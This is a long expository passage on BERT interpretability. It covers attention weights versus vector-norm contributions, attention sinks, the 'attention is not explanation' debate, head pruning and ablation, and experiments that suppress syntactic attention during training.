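The toy head works this way because the transformed vector of [SEP] is short. Kobayashi and colleagues asked whether the same is true of BERT. As the first section showed, a head's output for token *i* is a sum in which token *j* adds the vector $\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$. Since the weight is never negative, the length of this vector is the weight times the length of the transformed vector:

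$$\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert = \alpha_{ij} \lVert f(x_j) \rVert$$

Kobayashi and colleagues proposed using this product to measure how much a token contributes to a head's output. For the toy head, it gives the following values.

| Token that the head updates | Token attended to | Weight | Length of transformed vector | Weight × length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| soup | eat | 0.67 | 4 | 2.7 |
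| soup | soup | 0.09 | 2 | 0.18 |
| soup | [SEP] | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| eat | eat | 0.045 | 4 | 0.18 |
| eat | soup | 0.045 | 2 | 0.09 |
| eat | [SEP] | 0.91 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

When the head updates "soup", its verb ranks first by both attention weight and contribution, but [SEP] ranks second by weight and last by contribution. When the head updates "eat", [SEP] gets about twenty times the weight of "eat" but contributes less.

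Short vectors would also account for the small gradients. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the error with respect to the head's output at token *i*. The gradient with respect to a single weight is then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_{ij}} = g_i \cdot f(x_j)$$

and a short $f(x_j)$ makes it small, however large the weight is.

Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT-base on 992 of the Wikipedia segments that Clark and colleagues had used. When they multiplied each weight by the length of the token's transformed vector, they found that [SEP], [CLS], periods and commas generally contribute little, although these tokens receive much of the attention. Tokens with very large weights tend to have short vectors. The lengths within a head typically differ from their average by only about 22%, which seems too little to overturn a ranking by weight, but some heads vary far more. In head 2-4, the lengths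 range from 0.96 to 12.66.

They measured the rank correlation between attention weight and vector length, which would be −1 if larger weights always went with shorter vectors and 0 if the two were unrelated. The correlation is −0.69 for [SEP], −0.34 for [CLS], −0.25 for periods and commas, and −0.06 for all other tokens. Attention weights are therefore most misleading for special tokens, and they are at least not systematically wrong for ordinary words.

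Common words tend to have shorter transformed vectors than rare ones, with a rank correlation of 0.69 between length and rarity even when special tokens and punctuation are excluded. Attention weights correlate much more weakly with rarity (0.28). BERT thus seems to reduce the influence of words like "the" mostly through shorter vectors. This probably has little effect on the findings about grammar, because nearly all the heads that match a grammatical relation attend to a verb or a noun.

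The small contributions support one half of the no-op hypothesis, that attention to [SEP] adds little. The other half, that heads attend to [SEP] when their function does not apply, needs separate evidence, which for BERT consists mainly of examples such as head 8-10.

The product of weight and length ignores direction, so two contributions that point in opposite directions can both count as large even if they cancel out. It also measures only what a token adds to the output of one head, which later layers may not use.

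People have marked which source word corresponds to which target word in translations, and contributions match these marks better than attention weights do. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a German-to-English transformer with five different seeds and tried to recover the correspondences from its attention. In the best layer, choosing the German word with the largest weight gave an error rate of 29.8%, and choosing the one with the largest contribution gave 25.0%. A program built for the task, fast_align, had an error rate of 28.4%. Averaged over all layers, the error rates were 68.5% with weights and 60.4% with contributions, so using contributions helps, but the choice of layer matters much more.

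### A position is not a word

Even a large contribution from the position of "eat" need not be information about the word "eat", because earlier layers mix other tokens into the vector there. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured how far this mixing goes in BERT-base. Their method, Hidden Token Attribution, uses gradients to find out how strongly a vector inside the network responds to a tiny change in each token's starting vector. The share of token *i* in the vector $e_j$ at position *j* is

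$$c_{ij} = \frac{\lVert \partial e_j / \partial x_i \rVert}{\sum_{k} \lVert \partial e_j / \partial x_k \rVert}$$

where $x_i$ here stands for the starting vector of token *i*, before the first layer.

A token's median share of the vector at its own position is 30.6% after one layer, 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after the last layer. The vector at "eat" therefore depends mostly on other words, largely its near neighbours. But 10.7% is still a lot for one token, since the inputs had 58 tokens on average and an even split would give each about 1.7%. In the last two layers, the token at a position is still the largest single contributor to its vector in about 70% of cases.

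The original word is also easy to recover. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map from the final vectors back to the starting vectors, then chose the closest token from the few dozen in the same input. This identified 93% of tokens correctly, although choosing from BERT's whole vocabulary would have been harder. A small share is evidently enough to identify a word. So it is fair to say that head 8-10 attends to the verb's position and that the vector there still identifies the verb. But the information the head passes on from that position could be mostly about the surrounding words.

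A small attention weight can also be misleading, because earlier layers mix information between tokens. A head may put no weight on the verb and still receive information about it, if an earlier layer copied that information to another token that the head attends to.

Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Telling BERT's Full Story*, applied Hidden Token Attribution to single heads. Using 1,800 inputs of at most 64 tokens, they compared each head's attention weights with two sets of shares, one for how strongly the head's output responds to each vector entering the head and one for how strongly it responds to each original word.

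The attention weights agree well with the gradients for the vectors that enter the head, with a correlation above 0.85 for 90% of the heads. Part of this agreement is built in. If the weights stayed fixed, the gradient for each incoming vector would be its weight times a matrix that is the same for all tokens, so the gradient's size would be proportional to the weight. For this reason, Kobayashi and colleagues object that gradients, like attention weights, leave out the length of the vectors.

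The correlation with the original words falls below 0.5 for most heads after only four layers, and the median is below 0.25 in the last four layers. Most of the heads that match grammatical relations are in layers 4 to 9. Their attention patterns show where they take information from, but are a poor guide to which words that information is originally about.

Pascual and colleagues also found that the output of heads that attend mainly to [SEP] and [CLS] depends on the whole input when it is traced back to the original words. They concluded that [SEP] stores general context, which is close to the explanation that Clark and colleagues had rejected. But their method gives each original word a share of the output, and these shares always sum to 1, however small the output is. A head that adds almost nothing when it attends to [SEP] can therefore still have shares spread over the whole input.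 The vector lengths that Kobayashi and colleagues measured suggest that this is usually what happens, though they don't rule out that some heads do read context from [SEP].

### Different weights, same output

Brunner and colleagues found a further problem. When the input is long, different attention weights can produce the same output, so the output alone doesn't show which weights were used. Suppose the toy head receives a fourth token, "now", with the transformed vector (2, 1), halfway between (4, 0) for "eat" and (0, 2) for "soup". A weight of 0.2 on "now" then adds (0.4, 0.2) to the output, and so does a weight of 0.1 on "eat" together with 0.1 on "soup".

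Brunner and colleagues proved that such trade-offs are unavoidable when an input is long enough. The value vectors of a BERT-base head have 64 numbers, so the transformed vectors span at most 64 dimensions. Alternative weights must also sum to 1, which adds one more condition. With *n* tokens, there are therefore at least *n* − 65 independent ways to shift weight without changing the output, or at least 63 for an input of 128 tokens. Since the softmax makes every weight positive, a small enough shift never makes one negative.

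They therefore split each attention pattern into a part that affects the output and a part that does not, and called the first part effective attention. On Clark and colleagues' Wikipedia data, the peaks at [SEP] in the middle layers and at punctuation in the last layers both disappear from effective attention, which agrees with Kobayashi and colleagues' result. The method's drawbacks are that effective weights can be negative and that effective attention is normally the same as ordinary attention for inputs of up to 64 tokens. The part that does not affect the output is therefore rarely a problem for the tests of grammar, because few sentences in a treebank are longer than that.

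Non-uniqueness is also a less serious flaw than it may seem. The proof shows that other weights would have led to the same output, but not that the head could have produced them. Its queries and keys determine a single pattern of weights for each input. A 2019 dispute about other neural networks concerned much the same distinction.

### Is attention an explanation?

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and update an internal state at each step. Their networks read each text in both directions, and a single attention layer then took a weighted average of the states. The network made its decision from this average. Because each text has only one set of weights, it is easy to highlight the words with large weights and present them as the reason for the decision. Jain and Wallace asked whether this explanation is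 faithful, meaning that it identifies the words actually responsible for the output.

Jain and Wallace argued that if a large attention weight means that a word matters, attention weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance. They compared the weights with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word. Their measure of agreement, Kendall's τ, is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The average τ between attention and gradients was 0.37 for film reviews and only about 0.1 for posts about baseball or hockey. When they replaced the recurrent part of the network with a layer that processes each word separately, τ rose to about 0.65 on both. They suspected that the recurrent states had caused the weak agreement, because each state may contain information from any word in the text. Brunner and colleagues measured the same mixing problem in BERT.

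Jain and Wallace also expected very different weights to change the network's decision. They kept the rest of the network fixed and shuffled the weights at random. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the output almost unchanged. In one negative film review, the original attention focused on "waste", and the network put the probability of a positive review at 0.01. With the attention on "was" instead, the output was still 0.01. They argued that the two words can't both be responsible. They found such alternative weights for many texts in all their datasets. The main exception was hospital records that the network classified as showing diabetes, where a few words seem to determine the classification and moving attention away from them did change the output.

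Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison with other importance measures but not the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights for each text separately and inserted them by hand. No trained network had produced those weights, so Wiegreffe and Pinter did not consider them a rival account of how the network works. They also argued that attention may be one explanation of a prediction even if it is not the only one.

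They then checked whether the networks needed attention at all. With equal weights on all words, the F1 score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 for news topics, but from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes. Where attention makes so little difference to accuracy, as with news topics, other weights can be expected to work too, so some of Jain and Wallace's datasets were poor tests of the question.

For a fairer test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second network to imitate the first network's predictions while attending as differently as possible. They had considerable success. On film reviews, for example, the second network was as accurate as the first and its attention was clearly different, though the difference was less extreme than with weights inserted by hand.

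Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the imitator's weights were as informative as the originals. They gave fixed attention weights from various sources to a simple network that processes each word in isolation. The table shows the network's F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
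| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Imitator | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple network more than the weights it learned itself. So they contain information about which words are relevant, and this information is useful even outside the original network. The imitator's weights were much worse on every task except anaemia, and on film reviews they were worse than equal weights. The comparison is perhaps slightly unfair to the imitator, because its recurrent states, which the simple network lacks, could contain information from the whole text. It could therefore put a large weight on an odd word and still get the information it needed.

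The two papers differ less on the facts than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that a network can make the same predictions with different attention, and they warned against treating attention as the only faithful account of a decision. They defended a more modest use, in which an explanation must be plausible to people but need not describe how the network actually reached its decision. Jain and Wallace wanted faithfulness, and by that standard their caution is justified. The ease of finding alternative attention weights also depends on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the imitation method failed to produce different attention for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

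None of these experiments used BERT. There is even less reason to expect one of BERT's heads to explain a prediction faithfully, since the prediction depends on 144 heads and on the feed-forward networks between them. Clark and colleagues replied to Jain and Wallace that they were not trying to explain predictions, only to find out what BERT had learned. This is a fair reply about the attention patterns, because head 8-10 picks out the verb for most direct objects even if other weights would give the same output. But in making it, they also give up any claim that BERT relies on the head when it predicts a word.

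### Attention sinks

The puzzle about [SEP] extends well beyond BERT. Researchers now call a token an attention sink if it attracts a lot of attention but carries little information. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies of the phenomenon and counts BERT's [SEP] and [CLS] as early examples. In models that generate text, the usual sink is the first token, the only one visible from every position in the text. In Llama and other widely used models, it often receives the most attention in 98% of the heads. Image models also have sinks, typically in patches of plain background.

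Researchers still disagree about what causes attention sinks. One account is essentially the no-op hypothesis: the softmax forces heads to put their weight somewhere, and a sink absorbs the weight that isn't needed elsewhere. A second account treats a sink as a substitute for a bias, a constant that the head adds to its output whatever the input is. A no-op should add almost nothing to the output, while a bias can be large, so the short vectors of [SEP] favour the no-op account for BERT. A third account attributes sinks to massive activations, which are extreme values in a few entries of a few tokens' vectors. Others propose that sinks serve as fixed reference points that stabilise the model's vectors.

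*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) tested some of these ideas by training language models with 7 billion parameters from scratch and changing one feature at a time. In the table, the sink ratio is roughly the share of heads that have a sink. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Change to the model or its training | Sink ratio (%) | Largest activation | Perplexity |
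| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46.0 | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 44.7 | 520 | 9.8 |
| Fixed gate on each head | 41.3 | 1,884 | 10.1 |
| Input-dependent gate on each head | 6.4 | 186 | 10.1 |
| Training only on predictions with a long context | 13.0 | 38,470 | 10.1 |

Extra normalisation, which rescales the output of each block, removed most of the massive activations but left the sinks in place. Training only on predictions with at least about 1,000 preceding tokens reduced the number of sinks but made these activations ten times as large. Massive activations may help sinks to form in ordinary models, but evidently neither requires the other.

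The gates are the closest thing to a direct test of the no-op hypothesis. An input-dependent gate multiplies a head's output by a number computed from the current token's vector, so the head can reduce its output without a sink. With such gates, sinks almost disappeared and the model predicted text equally well. A fixed gate, which can't respond to the input, made little difference. A single input-dependent gate shared by all the heads was much less effective than separate gates, leaving the sink ratio at 31.2%. These results are what we would expect if each head uses the sink to reduce its output for particular tokens, as Clark and colleagues had suggested for [SEP].

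Sun and colleagues infer that a sink lets a head ignore distant text when only the local context is useful. They found that the heads with sinks mostly attend to nearby tokens, and that sinks became rare when training left out predictions from short contexts. This explanation is narrower than the original hypothesis, since the effect of head 8-10 seems to shrink depending on the type of word rather than on distance. It is also unclear how much of the result applies to BERT, which attends in both directions, normalises its vectors at a different point and was trained on much shorter texts.

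Developers have begun to build alternatives to sinks into their models. Su and colleagues mention gates in Qwen3-Next and a learned bias in GPT-OSS, which absorbs surplus attention that would otherwise go to a token. In models without such features, a large weight on a special token or the first token more likely means that a head is inactive than that the token matters.

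## Does BERT need the heads that track grammar?

An attention pattern shows what a head does while the network runs normally, but researchers have to remove something to find out whether BERT depends on that head. Most have switched off heads in a trained model and have usually found that BERT still performs well. Chen and colleagues instead penalised the grammatical patterns during training so that they never formed properly, and the resulting models were worse at grammar. The two results are compatible because switching off heads tests whether a trained model still needs them, while Chen and colleagues tested whether a model needs the patterns as it learns.

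### How many heads can BERT spare?

Michel and colleagues switched off the heads of two trained models one at a time. One was BERT-base after further training on MultiNLI, a task in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The other was a large transformer that translates English into French and has 96 heads in its encoder, the half that reads the English sentence. In both models, most heads made little difference. In the translation encoder, only 8 of the 96 had a statistically significant effect, and removing four of those eight improved the translations. At the threshold they used, about one of the 96 would pass by chance. The largest drop was 0.53 points from a BLEU score of 36.05. (BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100.)

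They then removed all but the best head in one layer at a time, leaving the other layers intact. BERT's accuracy never fell by more than one percentage point, and none of the losses was statistically significant. The translation model was less robust. Keeping only one head in the last layer of the attention that connects its two halves lowered its score by 13.56 BLEU points.

BERT can't do without all these heads at once, however. To remove many heads together, Michel and colleagues ranked them by an importance score:

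$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

Here $\xi_h$ is the switch on head *h*, and $L(x)$ is the model's error on input *x*. A head scores high if a small change to its switch raises or lowers the error a lot. About 40% of BERT's heads and 20% of the translation model's could be removed, lowest scores first, without a noticeable loss. Beyond that, performance fell sharply. Nearly any single head can be removed if the others stay, but the model needs most of its heads.

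The ranking partly carries over to a different kind of text. When Michel and colleagues repeated the single-head experiment on such text, the effects of removing each head correlated at more than 0.5 with the original effects. But they did not test whether the important heads were the ones that match grammatical relations.

### Do the important heads track grammar?

Translation models do seem to need the heads that track grammar. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, studied encoders with 48 heads and first sorted the heads by function. They called a head positional if its largest weight fell on the same neighbour, previous or next, at least 90% of the time. They called a head syntactic if it found subjects, objects, adjectives or adverbs at least 10% more accurately than a fixed-distance rule. In the English-to-Russian model, the best head for finding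 an object's verb was right 73% of the time, against 41% for the rule. One head in the first layer instead tended to attend to the rarest words in the sentence.

To prune the model, they multiplied each head's output by a gate $g_h$ and added a penalty for open gates to the training objective:

$$L = L_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_{h} \left(1 - P(g_h = 0)\right)$$

The sum is the expected number of open gates, so a larger $\lambda$ closes more of them. Ten heads were enough to stay within 0.15 BLEU points of the full English-to-Russian model. On film subtitles, an easier task, four heads came within 0.25 points. With 17 heads left, all the functions the researchers had identified were still present, and the positional and syntactic heads were removed last.

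This is the best evidence from pruning that grammatical heads matter, but it has two limitations. First, Voita and colleagues kept training the encoder while they pruned it, so a surviving head may have taken over a removed head's function. This retraining probably also helps explain why they could remove far more heads than Michel and colleagues. Second, translation into Russian makes unusual demands on grammar, because the form of a Russian noun depends on whether it is a subject or an object. BERT's usual test tasks may demand much less.

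Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, pruned BERT-base on GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks that includes MultiNLI. For each task, they removed the heads and feed-forward networks with the lowest importance scores for as long as the model kept at least 90% of its original performance. They repeated this with five seeds, which changed only the starting values of the final classifier.

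The heads that survived pruning varied between random seeds. If BERT solved a task with particular pieces of grammatical knowledge, much the same heads should have survived each time. Agreement between the seeds, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was between 0.15 and 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Most heads had similarly low importance scores, so small differences in score determined which ones were pruned.

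A few heads survived with all five seeds. Prasanna and colleagues checked whether these heads tended to have heterogeneous attention patterns, which Kovaleva and colleagues had considered the most likely to contain linguistic information. The correlation was almost zero, at 0.015. It was 0.025 when they multiplied attention weights by vector lengths, as Kobayashi and colleagues recommend.

This result is often relevant to claims about grammar, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because a heterogeneous pattern is a poor proxy for a grammatical function. A head like 8-10 can match a grammatical relation and still produce mostly stripes. The correlation shows that BERT does not preferentially keep heads with complicated patterns, but not whether it keeps the heads that Clark and colleagues identified.

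The discarded parts are also useful. Prasanna and colleagues built networks mostly from the heads and feed-forward networks that pruning had removed, and retrained them on each task. These networks averaged 0.67 on GLUE, about the same as good recurrent networks from before BERT. A BERT with random weights, pruned to the same size, averaged 0.52.

Kovaleva and colleagues tested more directly whether BERT needs the heads they had linked to meaning. They disabled a head by giving every token the same attention weight, so that the head still passed on information but no longer favored some tokens over others. Disabling either of the two heads that stood out for FrameNet's semantic roles did not lower accuracy on any of their seven tasks. Two other heads did matter for judging how similar two sentences are and whether one follows from the other. In the examples that the researchers inspected,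 both heads gave high weights to words that occurred in both sentences. This suggests that the model was matching words, which requires little grammar.

Disabling heads could also improve results. The largest gain from disabling a single head was between 0.1 and 1.2 points, depending on the task. Disabling all twelve heads in the first layer raised accuracy by 3.2 points on RTE, another task about whether one sentence follows from another. Some of that gain is probably luck, because RTE was the smallest of the seven datasets and 3.2 points was the best result among many combinations of layer and task. Still, for RTE and one other task, disabling a random head helped on average.

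### Why removal can mislead

These experiments all measure BERT's performance on GLUE tasks. If a model can do well on a task by matching words, removing a grammatical head won't hurt its score, even if the head is essential for something else. None of the experiments tested whether BERT without head 8-10 gets worse at predictions that depend on the link between a verb and its object.

The effect of removing heads also depends on how they are removed. Guan and colleagues compared two methods on a BERT-large trained to answer questions about a passage. They had sorted its 384 heads into four groups. For one group at a time, they either set the attention weights to zero or, as Kovaleva and colleagues had done, made them uniform, without retraining the model. The table gives the percentage of questions the model answered correctly.

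| Heads changed | Share of all heads (%) | Weights set to zero | Weights made uniform |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 82.9 | 82.9 |
| Mainly stripes | 13 | 81.4 | 53.2 |
| Broad attention | 26 | 79.9 | 74.7 |
| Broad attention with stripes | 34 | 73.3 | 9.1 |
| Nearby words | 26 | 4.6 | 1.3 |

Setting the output of the heads with stripes to zero changes little, but making their attention weights uniform does enough damage that they seem vital. The no-op hypothesis offers a likely explanation. These heads attend mostly to special tokens and punctuation, whose transformed vectors are short, so they normally add little and zeroing their output has little effect. With uniform weights, they instead add an average of the entire passage. The later layers have never received such an input from these heads, so the damage doesn't measure what the heads normally contribute.

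A zero can also be an unusual input if a head's output is normally large. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes an alternative, mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a dataset. This makes unusual values less likely but still removes everything the head does, including functions unrelated to grammar.

These problems can make a head look more important than it is, while backup can make it look less important. Suppose the toy head from the first section has an exact copy in the same layer, so "soup" receives (2.7, 0.2) twice, and a later layer recognises "soup" as an object whenever the first number is above 2. Removing either head alone makes no difference, but removing both stops the later layer from recognising "soup" as an object. Both heads would also get a low importance score, because turning down one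 switch slightly leaves the sum close to 5.4, far above the threshold.

The later layers may also change their output to compensate for the loss of a head, which researchers call self-repair. Kadem and Zheng point out that if the effect of removing one component depends on whether another is present, importance isn't a property of the component alone. BERT shows signs of such interactions. Prasanna and colleagues were left with 22% of the heads when they pruned only heads, but 49% when they pruned feed-forward networks as well. The feed-forward networks can evidently compensate for many missing heads, so an experiment that leaves these networks intact will make heads look less necessary.

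In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) measured how much a head's role depends on the other heads in four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They froze each model and gave every head a gate between 0 and 1 that scales its output. They then adjusted the gates to make the model predict the correct answers as well as possible, once with slight pressure to open the gates and once with slight pressure to close them. If a gate stays open despite the pressure to close, the head helps with the task. If it stays closed despite the pressure to open, the head interferes with the task. If it follows the pressure both times, the head is irrelevant to the task.

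The researchers ran the procedure ten times with different seeds. In a typical run, about a quarter of the heads helped with questions about syntax. Depending on the model, 0.7% to 1.5% of the heads helped in all ten runs, while 68% to 73% helped in at least one. If each run had picked a quarter of the heads at random, about 95% would have helped at least once and almost none would have helped in all ten. So a few heads help consistently, but the models can otherwise answer the questions with many different sets of heads. The sets varied less for mathematical problems, where 18% to 38% of the heads helped in every run.

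More than half of the heads also interfered with the syntax questions in at least one run. Nam and colleagues conclude that the same head can help or interfere depending on which others are active. If BERT is similar, whether it needs head 8-10 may depend on which other heads are switched off.

### Keeping the pattern from forming

Chen and colleagues argue that experiments on finished models can't show whether the heads that track grammar are essential. The heads may be a side effect of training that does nothing useful. Or they may have been useful only early in training and are now vestigial, like the human tailbone, but so entangled with the rest of the network that removing them does harm.

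They therefore intervened during training, by adding a term to BERT's usual objective:

$$L(x) = L_{\text{MLM}}(x) + \lambda \sum_{i} \sum_{x_j \in D(x_i)} \gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

$L_{\text{MLM}}$ is the error in masked-word prediction, and $D(x_i)$ is the set of words that depend on the word $x_i$ according to an automatic parser. The score $\gamma$ measures how strongly two words attend to each other:

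$$\gamma(x_i, x_j) = m_{ij} + m_{ji}$$

Here $m_{ij}$ is the largest weight that any head in any layer gives to $x_j$ when it updates $x_i$. If the toy head were the only head in the network, the score for "eat" and "soup" would be the sum of the weights in the two directions, 0.67 and 0.045, or about 0.71. Training minimises $L$, so a positive $\lambda$ penalises attention between a word and its dependents, and a negative $\lambda$ rewards it. Because the score uses the largest weight in the whole network, BERT can't avoid the penalty by moving the pattern to a different head and has to keep the weights on grammatical neighbours low in every head.

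To measure grammatical ability, Chen and colleagues used BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Only one sentence in each pair is acceptable, as in "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The researchers hid each word of a sentence in turn and added up the log-probabilities that BERT gave to the hidden words. BERT is correct if the acceptable sentence gets the higher total, so guessing would be right half the time.

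In ordinary training, the attention pattern appears before the grammatical ability. With all three seeds, BLiMP accuracy begins to rise abruptly shortly after the jump in the heads' score for matching grammar, while word prediction is still improving fast. This order is weak evidence that the pattern causes the ability, because much else changes in BERT during those few thousand steps. The models trained with the extra term are a better test.

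| Training | Steps | Word-prediction loss | GLUE average | BLiMP accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 100,000 | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Pattern suppressed throughout | 100,000 | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Pattern promoted throughout | 100,000 | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Pattern suppressed for 3,000 steps | 100,000 | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary | 300,000 | 1.55 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Pattern suppressed throughout | 300,000 | 1.76 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
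| Pattern promoted throughout | 300,000 | 2.17 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Pattern suppressed for 3,000 steps | 300,000 | 1.55 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

When Chen and colleagues suppressed the pattern throughout training, the abrupt rise in BLiMP accuracy did not occur, and the model scored 0.62 after 300,000 steps, compared with 0.75 for ordinary training. A score of 0.62 is still better than guessing, and they accept that BERT eventually finds other ways to represent some of the grammar. The size of the gap is uncertain because each score is an average over three seeds, with a standard error of 0.05.

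The GLUE column helps explain the pruning results. After 300,000 steps, the suppressed model scored 0.73 on GLUE and the ordinary one 0.74. If BERT can do these tasks almost as well when grammatical attention has never properly developed, it is unsurprising that heads with a linguistic function did not stand out when researchers pruned BERT on the same tasks.

Promoting attention to grammatical neighbours sped up learning at first but hurt word prediction later. At 100,000 steps the loss was 2.39, which means that the model gave the correct hidden word a typical probability of about 9%, compared with 17% after ordinary training. One plausible reason is that attention weights must sum to 1, so a head rewarded for attending to grammatical neighbours has less weight left for other useful words. BLiMP accuracy hardly changed, so ordinary training seems to produce as much grammatical attention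 as that test requires.

When the researchers stopped penalizing the pattern after 3,000 steps, the heads came to match grammar sooner and more strongly than in ordinary training, and word prediction was slightly better at 100,000 steps. By 300,000 steps the advantage had disappeared. Longer suppression delayed and weakened the jump in the heads' scores and, if it lasted long enough, prevented it.

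Chen and colleagues explain this by competition between two strategies. At around 6,000 steps, well before grammatical attention would normally appear, the suppressed models suddenly improve. The researchers think that these models learn to rely on the meaning of words farther away, and that grammatical attention normally crowds this out because it is simple and easy to learn. Lifting the penalty in the middle of this improvement produced the worst models, so the timing of a change in training can do damage regardless of what the change is.

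Across the 25 finished models in the MultiBERTs collection, which differ only in their seeds, they found no significant correlation between how well the heads match grammar and either BLiMP accuracy or word prediction. This seems to contradict the main finding, but all 25 models had ordinary training, so presumably none of them lacks the pattern. If BERT needs only a certain amount of it, differences above that amount won't matter. The promoted models fit this explanation, since their BLiMP accuracy began to rise sharply before the heads' scores had finished rising.

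### Grammar, or access to useful words?

The penalty applies to attention between any two words with a direct grammatical link, whatever purpose that attention serves. Such words are often close together and informative about each other. Seeing the verb in "eat the ___" makes the hidden word much easier to guess, even for someone who doesn't know what a direct object is. A model under the penalty loses direct access to many of the words most useful for prediction, and that alone might lower its performance on BLiMP.

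The suppressed model lost more than grammar, since the penalty also changed how it used local context in general. Chen and colleagues had the models predict a hidden word from stretches of text of various short lengths. In the saved checkpoints, ordinary BERT appeared to improve at every length at about the same time, while the suppressed model improved on long stretches first and on shorter ones later. The suppressed model's attention also depended less on distance, and the nearest words no longer received most of the weight.

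The promoted model, however, provides some evidence that the suppressed model's weakness in grammar isn't just a symptom of poor word prediction. At 100,000 steps, the promoted model predicted words much worse than the suppressed model, with a loss of 2.39 against 2.02, but scored higher on BLiMP, with 0.74 against 0.67. This comparison can't separate the effect of grammar from that of access to neighbouring words, though, because the promoted model has plenty of both.

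Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a property closely associated with grammatical attention could be responsible. They reply that their penalty is narrowly targeted, and that BLiMP accuracy rises after the heads' scores jump, even when they change the time of that jump. This is good evidence that the jump and the rise in accuracy are connected. But access to useful neighbours would shift along with the attention pattern, so the timing doesn't show which explanation is right.

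A different control might show whether grammar is responsible, by penalising attention between words that have no direct grammatical link but are equally far apart and equally helpful for predicting each other. If BLiMP accuracy fell just as much, grammar would have little to do with the drop. If accuracy did not fall, the case for grammar would be much stronger. Chen and colleagues do not report such an experiment.

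Even if grammar is what matters, Chen and colleagues' result concerns all the heads together. It suggests that BERT needs some heads to attend to grammatical neighbours while it learns, not that it needs head 8-10 specifically. BERT might also depend on such heads less once it is trained. Chen and colleagues mention earlier work in which neurons that respond selectively to one class of input turned out to be necessary only early in training.

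### Probes and grammatical performance

Probing BERT may be easier than retraining it, but may not show whether the model uses the grammar that a probe finds. If models do use that grammar, those with higher probe scores should do better on tests of grammar. The 25 MultiBERTs already cast doubt on a similar link for attention patterns. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025), which Graichen and colleagues cite in their review of research on syntax, addressed the question for probes. According to its subtitle, probing for syntax "fails to explain performance on targeted syntactic evaluations".

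The review contains a similar mismatch between probe results and model performance. Of 147 studies that use probes, 85% report recovering syntactic information, and the success rate is much the same for all kinds of grammatical phenomena. But the models' performance on BLiMP varies. Median accuracy is above 85% for every type of agreement but below 75% for several phenomena that also involve meaning, such as which noun a word like "himself" can refer to. The probes' success rates vary too little to explain these differences.

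BERT dominates this literature, but only about a fifth of the studies intervene in a model at all. Most papers that examine a model's internal workings analyse it after training, and few alter the training itself, as Chen and colleagues did.

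## Why is an explanation harder to test on natural text than on artificial data?

Chen and colleagues could not tell whether their penalty had damaged BERT's grammar or only its access to useful neighbouring words, because the two usually go together in English. They could have separated the two in an invented language. Explanations are also hard to test on natural text because nobody has a complete description of English to compare a network with, and any collection of sentences covers only a small part of what the network might receive.

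### No answer key

An explanation is harder to test on English text because no one has a complete description of the structure of English. When researchers train a network on sentences generated from a grammar they wrote, the grammar gives them that description. If someone proposes that an attention head links each closing bracket to its partner, they can look up the correct partner and check.

A treebank is the closest substitute, but it records one theory of grammar. When head 7-6 picks the "'s" in "the company's profits" and the treebank marks "company", no further fact about English decides between them. Theories also differ on very common relations. In "in the bowl", the scheme that Clark and colleagues used makes "bowl" depend on "in", while Universal Dependencies, which Htut and colleagues used, makes "in" depend on "bowl". This choice affects one of the findings about BERT. Under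 Universal Dependencies, the object of a preposition is no longer an exception to the rule that dependents attend to their parents, because the preposition is the dependent. But Universal Dependencies has no link from "with" to "eat" in "eat with a spoon", because "with" depends on "spoon".

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, argue that the lack of a known algorithm is a fundamental problem for interpreting how a network performs a task. Without a well-defined algorithm, researchers have no steps to compare with the network's internal values. Most of the impressive skills of language models have no such algorithm, because no other known program has those skills. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore trained networks on invented grammars, for which textbooks describe a parsing method. They wanted a task hard enough to require real parsing, so they rejected a grammar of English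 derived from the Penn Treebank. Its sentences average only 28 tokens, and a network with about 100,000 parameters can learn it.

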